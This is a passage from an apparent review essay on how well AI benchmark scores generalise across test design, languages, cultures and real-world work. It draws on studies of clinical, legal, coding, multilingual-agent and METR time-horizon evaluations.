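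Changes to the wording, answer format, marking or tools can move a score even if the questions are otherwise the same. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, gives a rough idea of how much wording matters. Two identical runs of one model agreed on 97.2% of the answers. When the researchers paraphrased 15 questions, the ten models gave consistent answers only 67% to 93% of the time. That range is imprecise because it comes from so few questions, but rewording clearly changed answers more often than rerunning did.

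Scores can drop suddenly, rather than steadily, as questions are distorted more. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), four older models scored fairly well through four levels of increasing distortion, then much worse at the fifth. The strongest model scored 98% on the undistorted questions and 65% at the fifth level. That level included questions with impossible premises, so the task itself had changed.

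Answer format can matter more than either. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) examines tests that give a model a chance to correct itself. A second attempt raised the score of one model, Hy3, by 8 points on GSM8K and 27.5 points on MMLU. Yet the model changed none of the answers that the marking program could read both times. The whole gain came from first attempts that the program could not read, perhaps because the model had used up its allotted length before stating an answer. The raw scores would therefore have suggested a skill at self-correction that the model had not shown. The result was exploratory and the rate of unreadable answers was unusually high, so 27.5 points is an extreme case.

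Marking rules and faulty tasks had a similar effect on scores on WorkBench, a test of office work such as handling email and customer records. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4 rose from 49% to 57% when the benchmark's makers corrected some tasks and made the marking fairer. The corrections affected only about 14% of the tasks. Someone comparing a 2024 score with a 2026 score could mistake those 8 points for progress.

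Tools usually raise scores, but by varying amounts. Web search added between 1.5 and 5.2 points in Jin and colleagues' five comparisons. On *AusClinBench* it raised all ten models' scores to between 84% and 95%. Scores rose even on questions where the researchers had expected search to do harm because the easiest answer to find online was out of date or came from another country. Wu and colleagues found that letting a model reason for longer added at most 5.7 points to its teamwork score.

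The third prediction was that repeating a procedure elsewhere would give similar results. The near-identical runs on *AusClinBench* are consistent with this, although they came from one team. It is harder to know whether the procedure is still the same. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on rules with several layers of exceptions, and accuracy rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April under the same model name. Either the model or something in the test set-up had changed. Two teams that tested a model of the same name a month apart could therefore get different results without either making a mistake.

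Shifts of 5 or 10 points are large compared with the gaps between leading models, and they fit the second prediction, that the design of a test matters a good deal. Whether it matters more than the language or the user is a separate question. The shifts are not directly comparable with the variation between designs in psychology, where the true effects had a median standard deviation of 0.23. The psychologists measured how much an effect varied, in standard deviations of people's responses, between designs that researchers had each chosen as a good way to answer the question. The AI figures are percentage points, describe scores rather than effects, and mostly come from a single deliberate change.

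To match the project on competition and morality more closely, researchers would ask 45 teams to each build a maths test, then give all 45 tests to the same few models. They would compare one model's lead over another on each test. Tests on which the other model led would correspond to the two designs in which competition improved behaviour.

### Scores fall, but rankings mostly hold

The best defence of benchmarks is that rankings generalise even though scores do not. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) examine this claim with a method from educational testing. They state the conclusion someone wants to draw from a score, list the conditions that would justify it, and narrow it where the evidence is weak. For ImageNet, the conclusion is that better scores show general progress in image recognition. They find that error rates do not carry over reliably to other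 sets of images, but the ranking of systems usually does.

Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt took six well-known methods that had improved results on ImageNet and retrained them on a different image collection, ImageNot, where they brought similar gains. Salaudeen and Hardt argue that stable rankings are enough to justify using a benchmark such as ImageNet to track engineering progress.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might happen. Suppose that each system has a level of skill and each image a level of difficulty, and that:

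Chance of a correct answer = Φ(skill − difficulty)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. On images of difficulty 0, a system with a skill of 2 gets 97.7% right and one with a skill of 1 gets 84.1%. If the difficulty rises to 0.5, they get 93.3% and 69.1%. Both scores fall and the better system's lead grows, but the order cannot change, however hard the images become. The model depends on the strong assumption that whatever changes between the two tests affects every system in the same way.

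Language model rankings often seem to stay roughly the same when contamination is controlled for or questions are reworded. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* gives a correlation of 0.997 between the usual rankings and rankings that control for contamination, because contamination raised most models' scores by similar amounts. Rankings also stayed relatively stable after paraphrasing in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*.

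When contamination is uneven, model rankings can change a great deal. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) used questions whose answers became known on particular dates, so a model might have read an answer if its training data ran late enough. Models were more accurate on questions whose answers they might have read, with gains ranging from 5 points for GPT-5.4 Mini to 26 points for Claude Sonnet. The correlation between model rankings on the full set and on the 94 questions whose answers no model could have seen was only 0.53. Claude Opus fell from 2nd place to 9th, and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th to 6th. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since 94 questions are too few to separate models that are nearly equal.

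Rankings can also change without contamination. On Hardy and colleagues' web-browsing leaderboard, for example, a new scaffold could put a different model first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked models as judges of other models' answers on three benchmarks, and only two judges stayed in the top three on all of them. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) relays a warning that rankings were more stable in the ImageNet era than on today's multi-task benchmarks, where adding weak models to a leaderboard can reorder the others. This can happen if, for example, the leaderboard scores each model by how many rivals it beats on each task.

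A high correlation across a whole leaderboard may also be little help in choosing between the best models. In Wu and colleagues' published scores, the rank correlation between the public and secret tasks is about 0.94 for all 18 models but zero for the top four. The same four models lead both lists, but Gemini 4 Argon drops from first on the public tasks to third on the secret ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 rises from fourth to second. All of these differences are within the margins of error. Jin and colleagues similarly describe their leaderboard as a set of tiers and advise against reading much into neighbouring ranks.

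The ImageNot evidence is also limited for anyone buying a language model, because Salaudeen and Hardt compared methods and retrained each one on the new images. A company usually buys a finished model that it cannot retrain for every new kind of question, so it needs the ranking of finished models to hold. A ranking also doesn't help much if the company needs to know whether any of the models is accurate enough to use.

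Psychology's debate about external validity has no close parallel to stable rankings with unstable scores. Its disputed findings are mostly average effects, and it has paid little attention to whether the same people score highest when the test changes. The closest is Many Labs 2's finding that the size of an effect depended more on which effect it was than on where researchers tested it. Rankings of AI systems are also easier to reproduce than most psychological findings. The systems that Recht and colleagues tested ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the original ImageNet, so a change of several points could not change most of the ranking, whereas the average effect of competition on moral behaviour was less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

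## Other languages, cultures and users

Using new photographs, rewritten sums or altered prompts doesn't change whose requests a test represents. The second prediction was that changing the people would matter less than changing the test, and comparing languages and cultures is the obvious way to check it. The WEIRD critique also applies here almost unchanged, because someone has to decide whose knowledge the questions cover, whose scores count as "human" and whose reactions stand for those of all users.

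### American questions in 42 languages

Developers have often tested models in other languages by translating MMLU, whose 57 subjects include American history and law. A Swahili speaker still has to know American law to answer a translated question about it. To find out how common such questions are, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (*Global MMLU*, 2024) took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and recruited 200 people to review them. At least three reviewers judged each question on whether it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. If half or more thought it did, the question counted as culturally sensitive.

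The reviewers put 28% of the questions in this category. Of those about a single region, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% about Europe. Of those about a single culture, 86.5% were about Western culture and 1.1% about African culture. Sensitive questions made up 68% of the humanities questions but only 2% or 3% of those in science and maths (the paper gives two slightly different counts). Singh and colleagues also write that 28% of the questions need knowledge of Western cultures, which is a slight overstatement because the 28% includes some questions about other parts of the world.

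They then ranked 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the whole sample and on each kind of question. An average of 5.7 models per language changed rank when only the sensitive questions counted, compared with 3.4 when only the neutral ones did. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them would resemble the overall ranking even if the questions had been sorted at random. More than half of the sensitive questions also come from the humanities, so a model may have moved up because it is good at philosophy rather than because it knows more about the West.

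A question about American law is reasonable in a test of what American students learn, but it is a poor test of how useful a model will be in Nairobi, even when perfectly translated into Swahili.

### Bad translations and real gaps

A model can score lower in another language because it is worse in that language, or because the translators or the marking program made mistakes. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a well-known set of 250 school maths problems from GSM8K that professional translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but 80% in French. For the best models, mistakes in translation or marking explained nearly the whole difference between languages.

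Models answering in French sometimes wrote two thousand as "2.000", which the marking program read as 2. Changing how the program read numbers raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points. Some of the translations were also wrong: one German problem asked how many girls were in the scouts, when the English asked how many were not. After the researchers corrected the problems, including 22 of the English ones, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French, a difference of three problems. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores in the best and worst languages were now at most two points apart.

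The repair was partly circular, because Peter and colleagues retranslated a problem when most of the strong models failed it and kept revising until models could solve it. They may have removed some real failures along with the bad translations. Smaller models still had gaps between languages on the corrected problems. GPT OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

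Machine translation causes similar problems. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied five benchmarks machine-translated into 20 European languages. Translation errors were associated with accuracy drops of about 6 to 8 points, even after the researchers accounted for faults in the English originals. As with contamination, the errors changed the scores more than the rankings.

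Equal maths scores across languages also don't mean that a model is equally good in every language. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, tested three open models, each with and without extended reasoning. Scores on translated competition maths correlated at 0.94 with scores on competition maths in English, but hardly at all with users' ratings of the models. The models nearly always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. A translated maths test could easily measure maths and little else, though six results are very few for a correlation.

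Skorobogat and colleagues also had models translate passages into other languages and back. On a scale where 80 counts as fit for use, leading open models scored above 88 with widely used languages and below 50 with those with little training text. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that, across a wide range of languages, models that translated competently were often close to guessing at spotting grammatical errors.

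### Agents outside English

The gap between English and other languages is clearer on practical tasks than on school maths. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated a benchmark in which an agent uses email, a calendar and other apps on a simulated phone. They tested seven agents in English and ten other languages, and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Every agent did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points, though their ranking hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 82.7% to 73.6% and GPT-5.4 from 68.4% to 58.5%.

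The researchers had an AI system compare Claude's failed attempts with its successful English ones to separate the causes of the gap. They attributed 55% of the gap to Claude's own mistakes, 35% to translation and 10% to marking. Human reviewers agreed with the system on 128 of the 140 failures they checked. Claude's gap on single attempts was 14 points, so its own mistakes would account for roughly 8 of them.

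One translation failure involved a request for events whose titles began with "Research". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" with words for job titles, and Claude failed every attempt in those languages but succeeded every time in English.

Other cases are harder to classify. Chinese and Japanese nouns usually have no plural form, so an accurate translation may not show whether the user wants one thing changed or several. If the agent then changes too many, Caciolai and colleagues count that as the agent's failure. That makes sense for predicting what Chinese speakers will experience, but the agent might understand Chinese well and be too quick to act on an unclear request.

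The largest gaps are in languages with little text to train on. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) found that GPT-4o's average score in 11 African languages was 12 to 19.9 points below its English score, depending on the test. *MMLU-ProX* (2025) reports accuracy as low as 0.6% for some models in certain African languages. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test would score higher, so these models may have failed to give answers that the marking program could read. Scores also vary widely among African languages. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili and Zulu as in English, but did worst in Wolof, Luganda and Oromo.

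Newer models may have narrowed these gaps, but larger size alone does not seem to narrow them. Caciolai and colleagues tested four models from one family. The largest did 12.7 points worse outside English, and the other three did 7.5 to 10.4 points worse. Anthropic acknowledges in its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that output quality varies by language.

### Who counts as human

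Whether a model performs at "human level" can depend on which humans it is compared with. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave two human scores when they released MMLU in 2020. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace, got 34.5% of the questions right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get 89.8%, based on strong candidates' scores in real exams and on educated guesses where they had no exam scores. A model that scored 60% would therefore be well above the first group and well below the second. On GPQA, experts who had or were studying for a doctorate in the subject averaged about 65%.

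Nationality matters far less than education on tests like these, but it may matter a good deal when researchers compare a model's values or judgements with those of "humans", as Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) argue in *Which Humans?* Their team, which included Joseph Henrich, a co-author of the WEIRD paper, put questions from the World Values Survey to a model they call "GPT", which *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists as GPT-3.5. They sampled 1,000 responses to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations.

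The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. The further a nation was from the United States on an index of cultural distance, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations). In another task, the model chose which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, go together. Westerners tend to pair things of the same kind (hair and beard), while people in many other places pair things used together. The model's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

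Atari and colleagues criticise others for writing about "humans" in general, but their own abstract describes "LLMs" in general after tests of what appears to be a single model. The abstract also links the correlation of −0.70 to "cognitive psychological tasks", although it came from the values survey. They quote OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 reached human-level performance on some professional and academic tests, but the values survey has little bearing on that claim. A model could answer questions about religion as an American would and still do as well as a Pakistani medical student in a Pakistani medical exam.

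Later studies suggest that other, newer models also lean Western. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini personal dilemmas from ten countries. On average, the models' advice was more individualist than survey data from those countries would suggest, and the gap was largest for Nigeria. The exception was Japan, where the models seemed to follow a traditional stereotype and gave less individualist advice than the survey answers would suggest. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) also found a Western lean across twelve models, but concluded that a model's position on a cultural map depends at least as much on the survey as on the training data.

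Some researchers are careful to say which people they compare models with. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) compares 75 models with 376 American adults from the recruitment site Prolific, and treats their answers as an American reference, not a general human standard. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), which used 303 American workers from the same site, warns that a model that matched these workers' judgements would probably not match those of people elsewhere.

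### Explanations tested on Western users

Studies of how people react to AI are psychology experiments, and they draw on the same kinds of participants as other psychology research. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 studies, published between 2012 and 2022, of systems that explain their outputs to users. Almost half (48.1%) did not report where the participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 (81.3%) had only WEIRD participants.

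Of those 107 studies, 75 (70.1%) stated at least one conclusion about people, users or humans without restricting it to the group they had tested. A typical example is that "humans often fail to trust an AI when they should". Studies with broad conclusions did not have noticeably more diverse samples. Unrestricted claims appeared in 63 of the 87 studies with only WEIRD participants and 7 of the 11 with mixed samples. Peters and Carman used a strict rule, counting a study even if it made only one broad claim and the paper described its limits elsewhere. But in 193 of the 206 papers, they found no awareness that culture might affect how far the results applied.

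Culture may affect which explanations people find satisfying. In several psychology studies, Western participants tended to explain behaviour by what a person believed or wanted, while participants in countries such as India and China put more weight on social roles and circumstances. Most explainable-AI systems give the first sort of explanation, for example by describing how confident the system is. Peters and Carman suspect that many users outside the West would find this less satisfying, but none of the 206 studies they reviewed tested it. Their review therefore shows that researchers made claims beyond their evidence, but not that those claims are false.

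### Proofs, programs and everything else

A sceptic could reply that culture matters little to the tasks on which AI has made its most impressive progress, because whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests doesn't depend on the country. The evidence supports this limited claim. Few of MMLU's science and maths questions needed cultural knowledge, and the leading models solved corrected school maths problems about equally well in all the languages tested. Caciolai and colleagues closely examined three agents on the phone tasks, and these agents failed checks on quantities, such as the number of emails retrieved, about as often in other languages as in English.

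This is a good answer to the WEIRD critique when the claim is that a model can solve a certain kind of problem, but it does not show that the model will be equally useful to everyone who has that problem. Managing a calendar requires little cultural knowledge, yet every agent was worse at phone tasks in languages other than English, mainly because it took the wrong number of actions or wrote a poor reply. A programmer in Hanoi likewise has to explain what the program should do before anyone can test it. The argument also does not support claims about advice, values or what users find convincing, because there may be no single right answer across countries.

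The second prediction holds up well for mathematics in widely used languages. After the translations and marking were corrected, the strongest models' scores differed by two points or less between languages, whereas changing how the marking program read numbers had shifted GPT-5's French score by 10 points. This resembles psychology, where results varied much less between populations than between study designs.

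The prediction is in doubt for agents. Their gaps of 9 to 18 points are at least as large as most of the shifts from new wording or marking rules. Almost half of Claude's gap was due to translation and marking, which are part of the test's design, so changes of language and of test design may matter about equally. A change of scaffold can have a far larger effect. Kimi 2.6, an open model, scored close to zero with the scaffold that the other agents used and 66.5% in English with another. However, a software incompatibility caused the low score, so a competent evaluator would not have accepted it as a measure of the model's ability.

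The prediction probably fails for languages with little training text, where gaps of 12 to 20 points were common in older models. Psychology's evidence came mostly from similar populations, so it is no reassurance about these languages. To compare the effect of language with the effect of prompts, scaffolds and marking rules, evaluators would need to give the same models the same tasks in several languages, including some like Wolof as well as French and German, and try several reasonable versions of each of these choices in every language.

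## From benchmark tasks to real work

A company that picks a model for its benchmark score usually wants the model to do a job, and the score is only part of the evidence that it can. A benchmark of legal questions, for example, measures only the model's answers. A law firm that relies on the score also assumes that a product built on the model will draft good memos, that the firm's lawyers will catch the product's mistakes, and that clients will get equally good advice for less money.

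In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (July 2026), Reynolds treats such arguments as chains. A chain can fail even when there is good evidence for every link, because the studies behind the links may concern different things. To check for this, Reynolds describes each study by five features, which overlap with Cronbach's facets, and compares each study with the next.

| Feature | In the benchmark study | In the law firm |
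|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a model | The model with a legal database, prompts and a lawyer's review |
| Population | New questions written to the benchmark's templates | Two kinds of research request from the firm's files |
| Conditions | The prompt, the tools and the marking program | The firm's database and its instructions to reviewers |
| Outcome | A correct answer | A serious defect left in the final memo |
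| Period | The test date | The next six months |

Someone could describe both columns as "AI doing legal tasks", although they differ in every row.

### Two sound studies that do not connect

Reynolds gives a hypothetical example. In one study, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts with each question. In another, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a product that finds its own sources. Multiplying the two figures gives 89%, but that does not measure the memos' reliability, because neither study tested whether the product finds the right cases. The model in the first study never had to search, and the lawyers in the second checked only whether the cited cases existed. Suppose that in 20% of requests the product misses a controlling case, meaning one that the court has to follow. A fifth of the memos that leave the firm would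 then be seriously defective, even though both studies' results are true.

Even when two studies do measure the same thing, combining them can give the wrong answer. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of a draft (defective or sound) and Z a defect in the final memo after review. Then:

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

The sum runs over the possible states d of the draft. One study might estimate the last term, which is how often systems with a given score write defective drafts. Another might estimate how often defects survive review, averaged over all the systems, but the formula uses the survival rate for systems with that particular score. The average is a safe substitute only if, once we know whether a draft is defective, knowing the score doesn't help us predict whether the final memo will be defective. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

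A firm that assumes its lawyers catch the same share of defects from every system can buy the worse one. Suppose two systems each write 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are defective for the high scorer and 300 for the low scorer. Lawyers catch 360 of the 400 defects, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts 10 defective final memos for the high scorer and 30 for the low scorer. But suppose the low scorer mostly invents citations, which reviewers easily spot, while the high scorer mostly leaves out cases, which are harder to notice. If the lawyers catch 291 of the low scorer's defects and 69 of the high scorer's, the overall rate is still 90%, but the high scorer has 31 defective final memos and the low scorer has 9.

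The firm could avoid the problem by testing the product on its own work. Reynolds illustrates this with invented results for 200 requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employer must give. Before review, 38 of the termination answers and 52 of the notice answers had a serious defect. After review, 1 and 18 did. The firm could reasonably use the product for termination clauses but not for notice periods. It could make that decision without knowing whether the benchmark score had predicted anything, which it couldn't learn from testing only one system.

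Reynolds accepts that existing theories of test validity already cover all this, and offers comparing features as a practical way to apply them. The comparison can identify a mismatch but not how much it matters. No two studies match in every row, so a determined sceptic could use the table to dismiss any benchmark. We need measurements to learn which differences change results, and the measurements are most informative when only one row changes.

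### Good answers, poor conversations

Andrew Bean and colleagues came close to this in medicine. For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to medical interactions* (2025), they gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of a medical problem, drawn from a set of ten, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would.

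When the models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

The medical problems and the models were the same in both parts of the study, so most of the 60-point gap in naming conditions must come from the conversations. Some people left out important symptoms. The models often mentioned a relevant condition that the person did not include in the final answer. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the real people and poorly predicted where real people would fail.

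The participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or less calmly. All three models are also long out of date. The figures apply to the chatbots of 2024, and a current model might close part of the gap by asking about missing symptoms. There is still reason to expect some gap, because a test that supplies a complete description doesn't measure whether a model can get one from a patient.

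A field study in Nairobi, also using GPT-4o, had a better result. Penda Health, a chain of clinics, and OpenAI built a tool that read clinicians' notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

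In the Nairobi study, the user was a trained clinician, and the tool gave advice without needing a good question first. The contrast with Bean and colleagues' study suggests that the same model can be far more useful in one arrangement than in another, although the two studies also differ in their patients, tasks and measures. The Nairobi result also depends on which outcome is measured. Of the patients treated with the tool, 3.8% later reported that they were no better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it, a difference that chance could explain. Fewer errors in the records may well lead to healthier patients, but this study was too small to establish that.

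### Code that passes its tests

In programming, the best-known field result seemed to contradict the benchmarks. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

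The trial did not refute coding benchmarks, because they had never measured how much time a model saves an expert. It tested developers using AI rather than a model alone, drew its tasks from huge projects with many unwritten standards, and measured how long the work took. With so many differences from the benchmarks, nobody can say which was responsible for the result. The developers' deep knowledge of their own code probably mattered, since it left the AI less to add. Their misjudgement of the AI's effect may be the more lasting finding. If people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds up or slows down their own work, surveys in which programmers report large time savings are weak evidence.

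METR no longer found a slowdown in a second trial, which used newer tools, began in August 2025 and was reported in February 2026. Developers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considered these figures unreliable because some developers refused to join a study that might make them work without AI, and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger.

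METR's study of code review isolates a different cause. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix a real problem in an open-source project, and automated tests check the fix. METR asked maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review fixes by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some human-written code. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), their reasons included poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions.

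The tasks and the code were the same under both ways of marking, so this gap comes entirely from the outcome measure. The gap overstates how much of the agents' work was wasted, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise rejected code and try again. But a manager who took the benchmark score as the share of problems that an agent could fix without help would have been wrong by a factor of about two.

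### Legal tools that promised no hallucinations

Courts punish people who submit invented citations, so companies that sell legal research tools connected their models to databases of real cases. One advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Varun Magesh and colleagues tested such products in 2024 with more than 200 legal queries. Their paper, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), reports hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest vendors. One Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the queries.

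Reynolds uses this as a real case of a missing link. The vendors inferred what the whole product would write from a property of one component, the database of genuine cases, and had published no evidence for that step. The outcome also changed, from linking to real cases to avoiding hallucination. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it, so a tool can link only to real cases and still hallucinate. The database did help a good deal, since GPT-4 without one hallucinated on 43% of the queries.

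The researchers used their own queries, some of them deliberately difficult, so 17% is not an estimate of how often a practising lawyer would meet a hallucination. The study also didn't include lawyers, who might have caught the mistakes. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which 127 law students did realistic legal tasks. Some used Vincent AI, a tool with a legal database, some used OpenAI's o1-preview without one, and some used no AI. Both tools made students faster on most tasks. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, a better result than the error rates of similar tools might suggest.

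The products have changed since then. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that four AI products that Magesh and colleagues had not tested each scored a few points above a group of lawyers on legal research questions. This is evidence that the tools improved, but the test also used set questions, so it doesn't show how often errors reach a court or a client.

### Measuring tasks by their length

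A percentage score gives little idea of how big a job a model can do. METR addresses this with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and the model itself may be much quicker. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, evaluators first estimate the human time for each task and then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

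P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 0.7, the model completes 50% of four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. A four-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can reliably finish four hours of work.

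The tasks are mostly software problems that a program can mark. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the collection grew from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Long tasks are expensive to write and time, so the estimates for the best models rest on few of them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that results become more sensitive to analysts' choices as models complete most of the tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

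The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that including the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, so comparing models only with people who succeeded underrates the models. If the timings were systematically wrong by as much as individuals differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

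The same increase in task length does not always add the same difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) allowed the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI to curve, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. A model's horizon could therefore jump from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

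In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, publicly available models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

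Models did worse on tasks that are harder to score. When they had to design new AI evaluations, METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they are improving on such tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

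One explanation for the difference is that developers train models heavily on problems that a program can check, because each check gives the model a signal to learn from. If so, the time horizon is measured on the kind of task that models do best. But the difference may also come from the marking, since experts judge the tasks that programs can't. A design that an expert finds useless might have passed an automatic test if METR had been able to write one, just as the code that maintainers rejected had passed its tests. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks without automatic tests to remain hard to establish.

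### Agents on employees' own tasks

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work, on tasks that nobody designed as tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is broadly consistent with a horizon of 27 hours, or about three working days.

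*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports more detailed and less flattering figures from November. Working without help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. If 46% counts as roughly half, the agents' horizon on these research tasks is only a few hours. The two announcements are compatible, since an agent can complete some tasks that take days and still fail more than half of those that take a few hours.

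The gap looks far bigger when work has to be right most of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated horizons at 80% success from METR's results and an index of benchmark scores, then compared them with the companies' internal data. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. His figures put the horizon on OpenAI's tasks at roughly 12 minutes.

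These ratios are less reliable than they look. Naam divides an extrapolation by an internal measurement with its own definitions of tasks and success. His essay also discusses the objection that employees sometimes ask for the impossible, which would lower the agents' success rate even if they never made a mistake. And Anthropic, whose models may be ahead, had not published comparable data. But even if the true ratio were well below 33, the extrapolated horizons would still be a poor forecast of daily work.

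OpenAI's figures for different kinds of work suggest that the choice of task explains part of the gap. Success ranged from 25% to 79% within one company, so an average over one mix of tasks could easily mislead someone with a different mix. The rest of the gap may come from who writes the request and how the result is marked. An employee may leave out background that a test designer would include, as Bean and colleagues' participants left out symptoms, and may reject work that an automatic test would pass. Researchers could separate these causes by sampling employees' requests, rewriting half of them with full instructions, and marking every result both by automatic tests and by the employee's verdict.

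METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI speeds up a whole company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. The rate comes from an index of benchmark scores, so the estimate shows faster progress on benchmarks. How much faster useful abilities are improving depends on how well benchmark gains carry over to real work, which remains uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

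### An agent that succeeds 70% of the time

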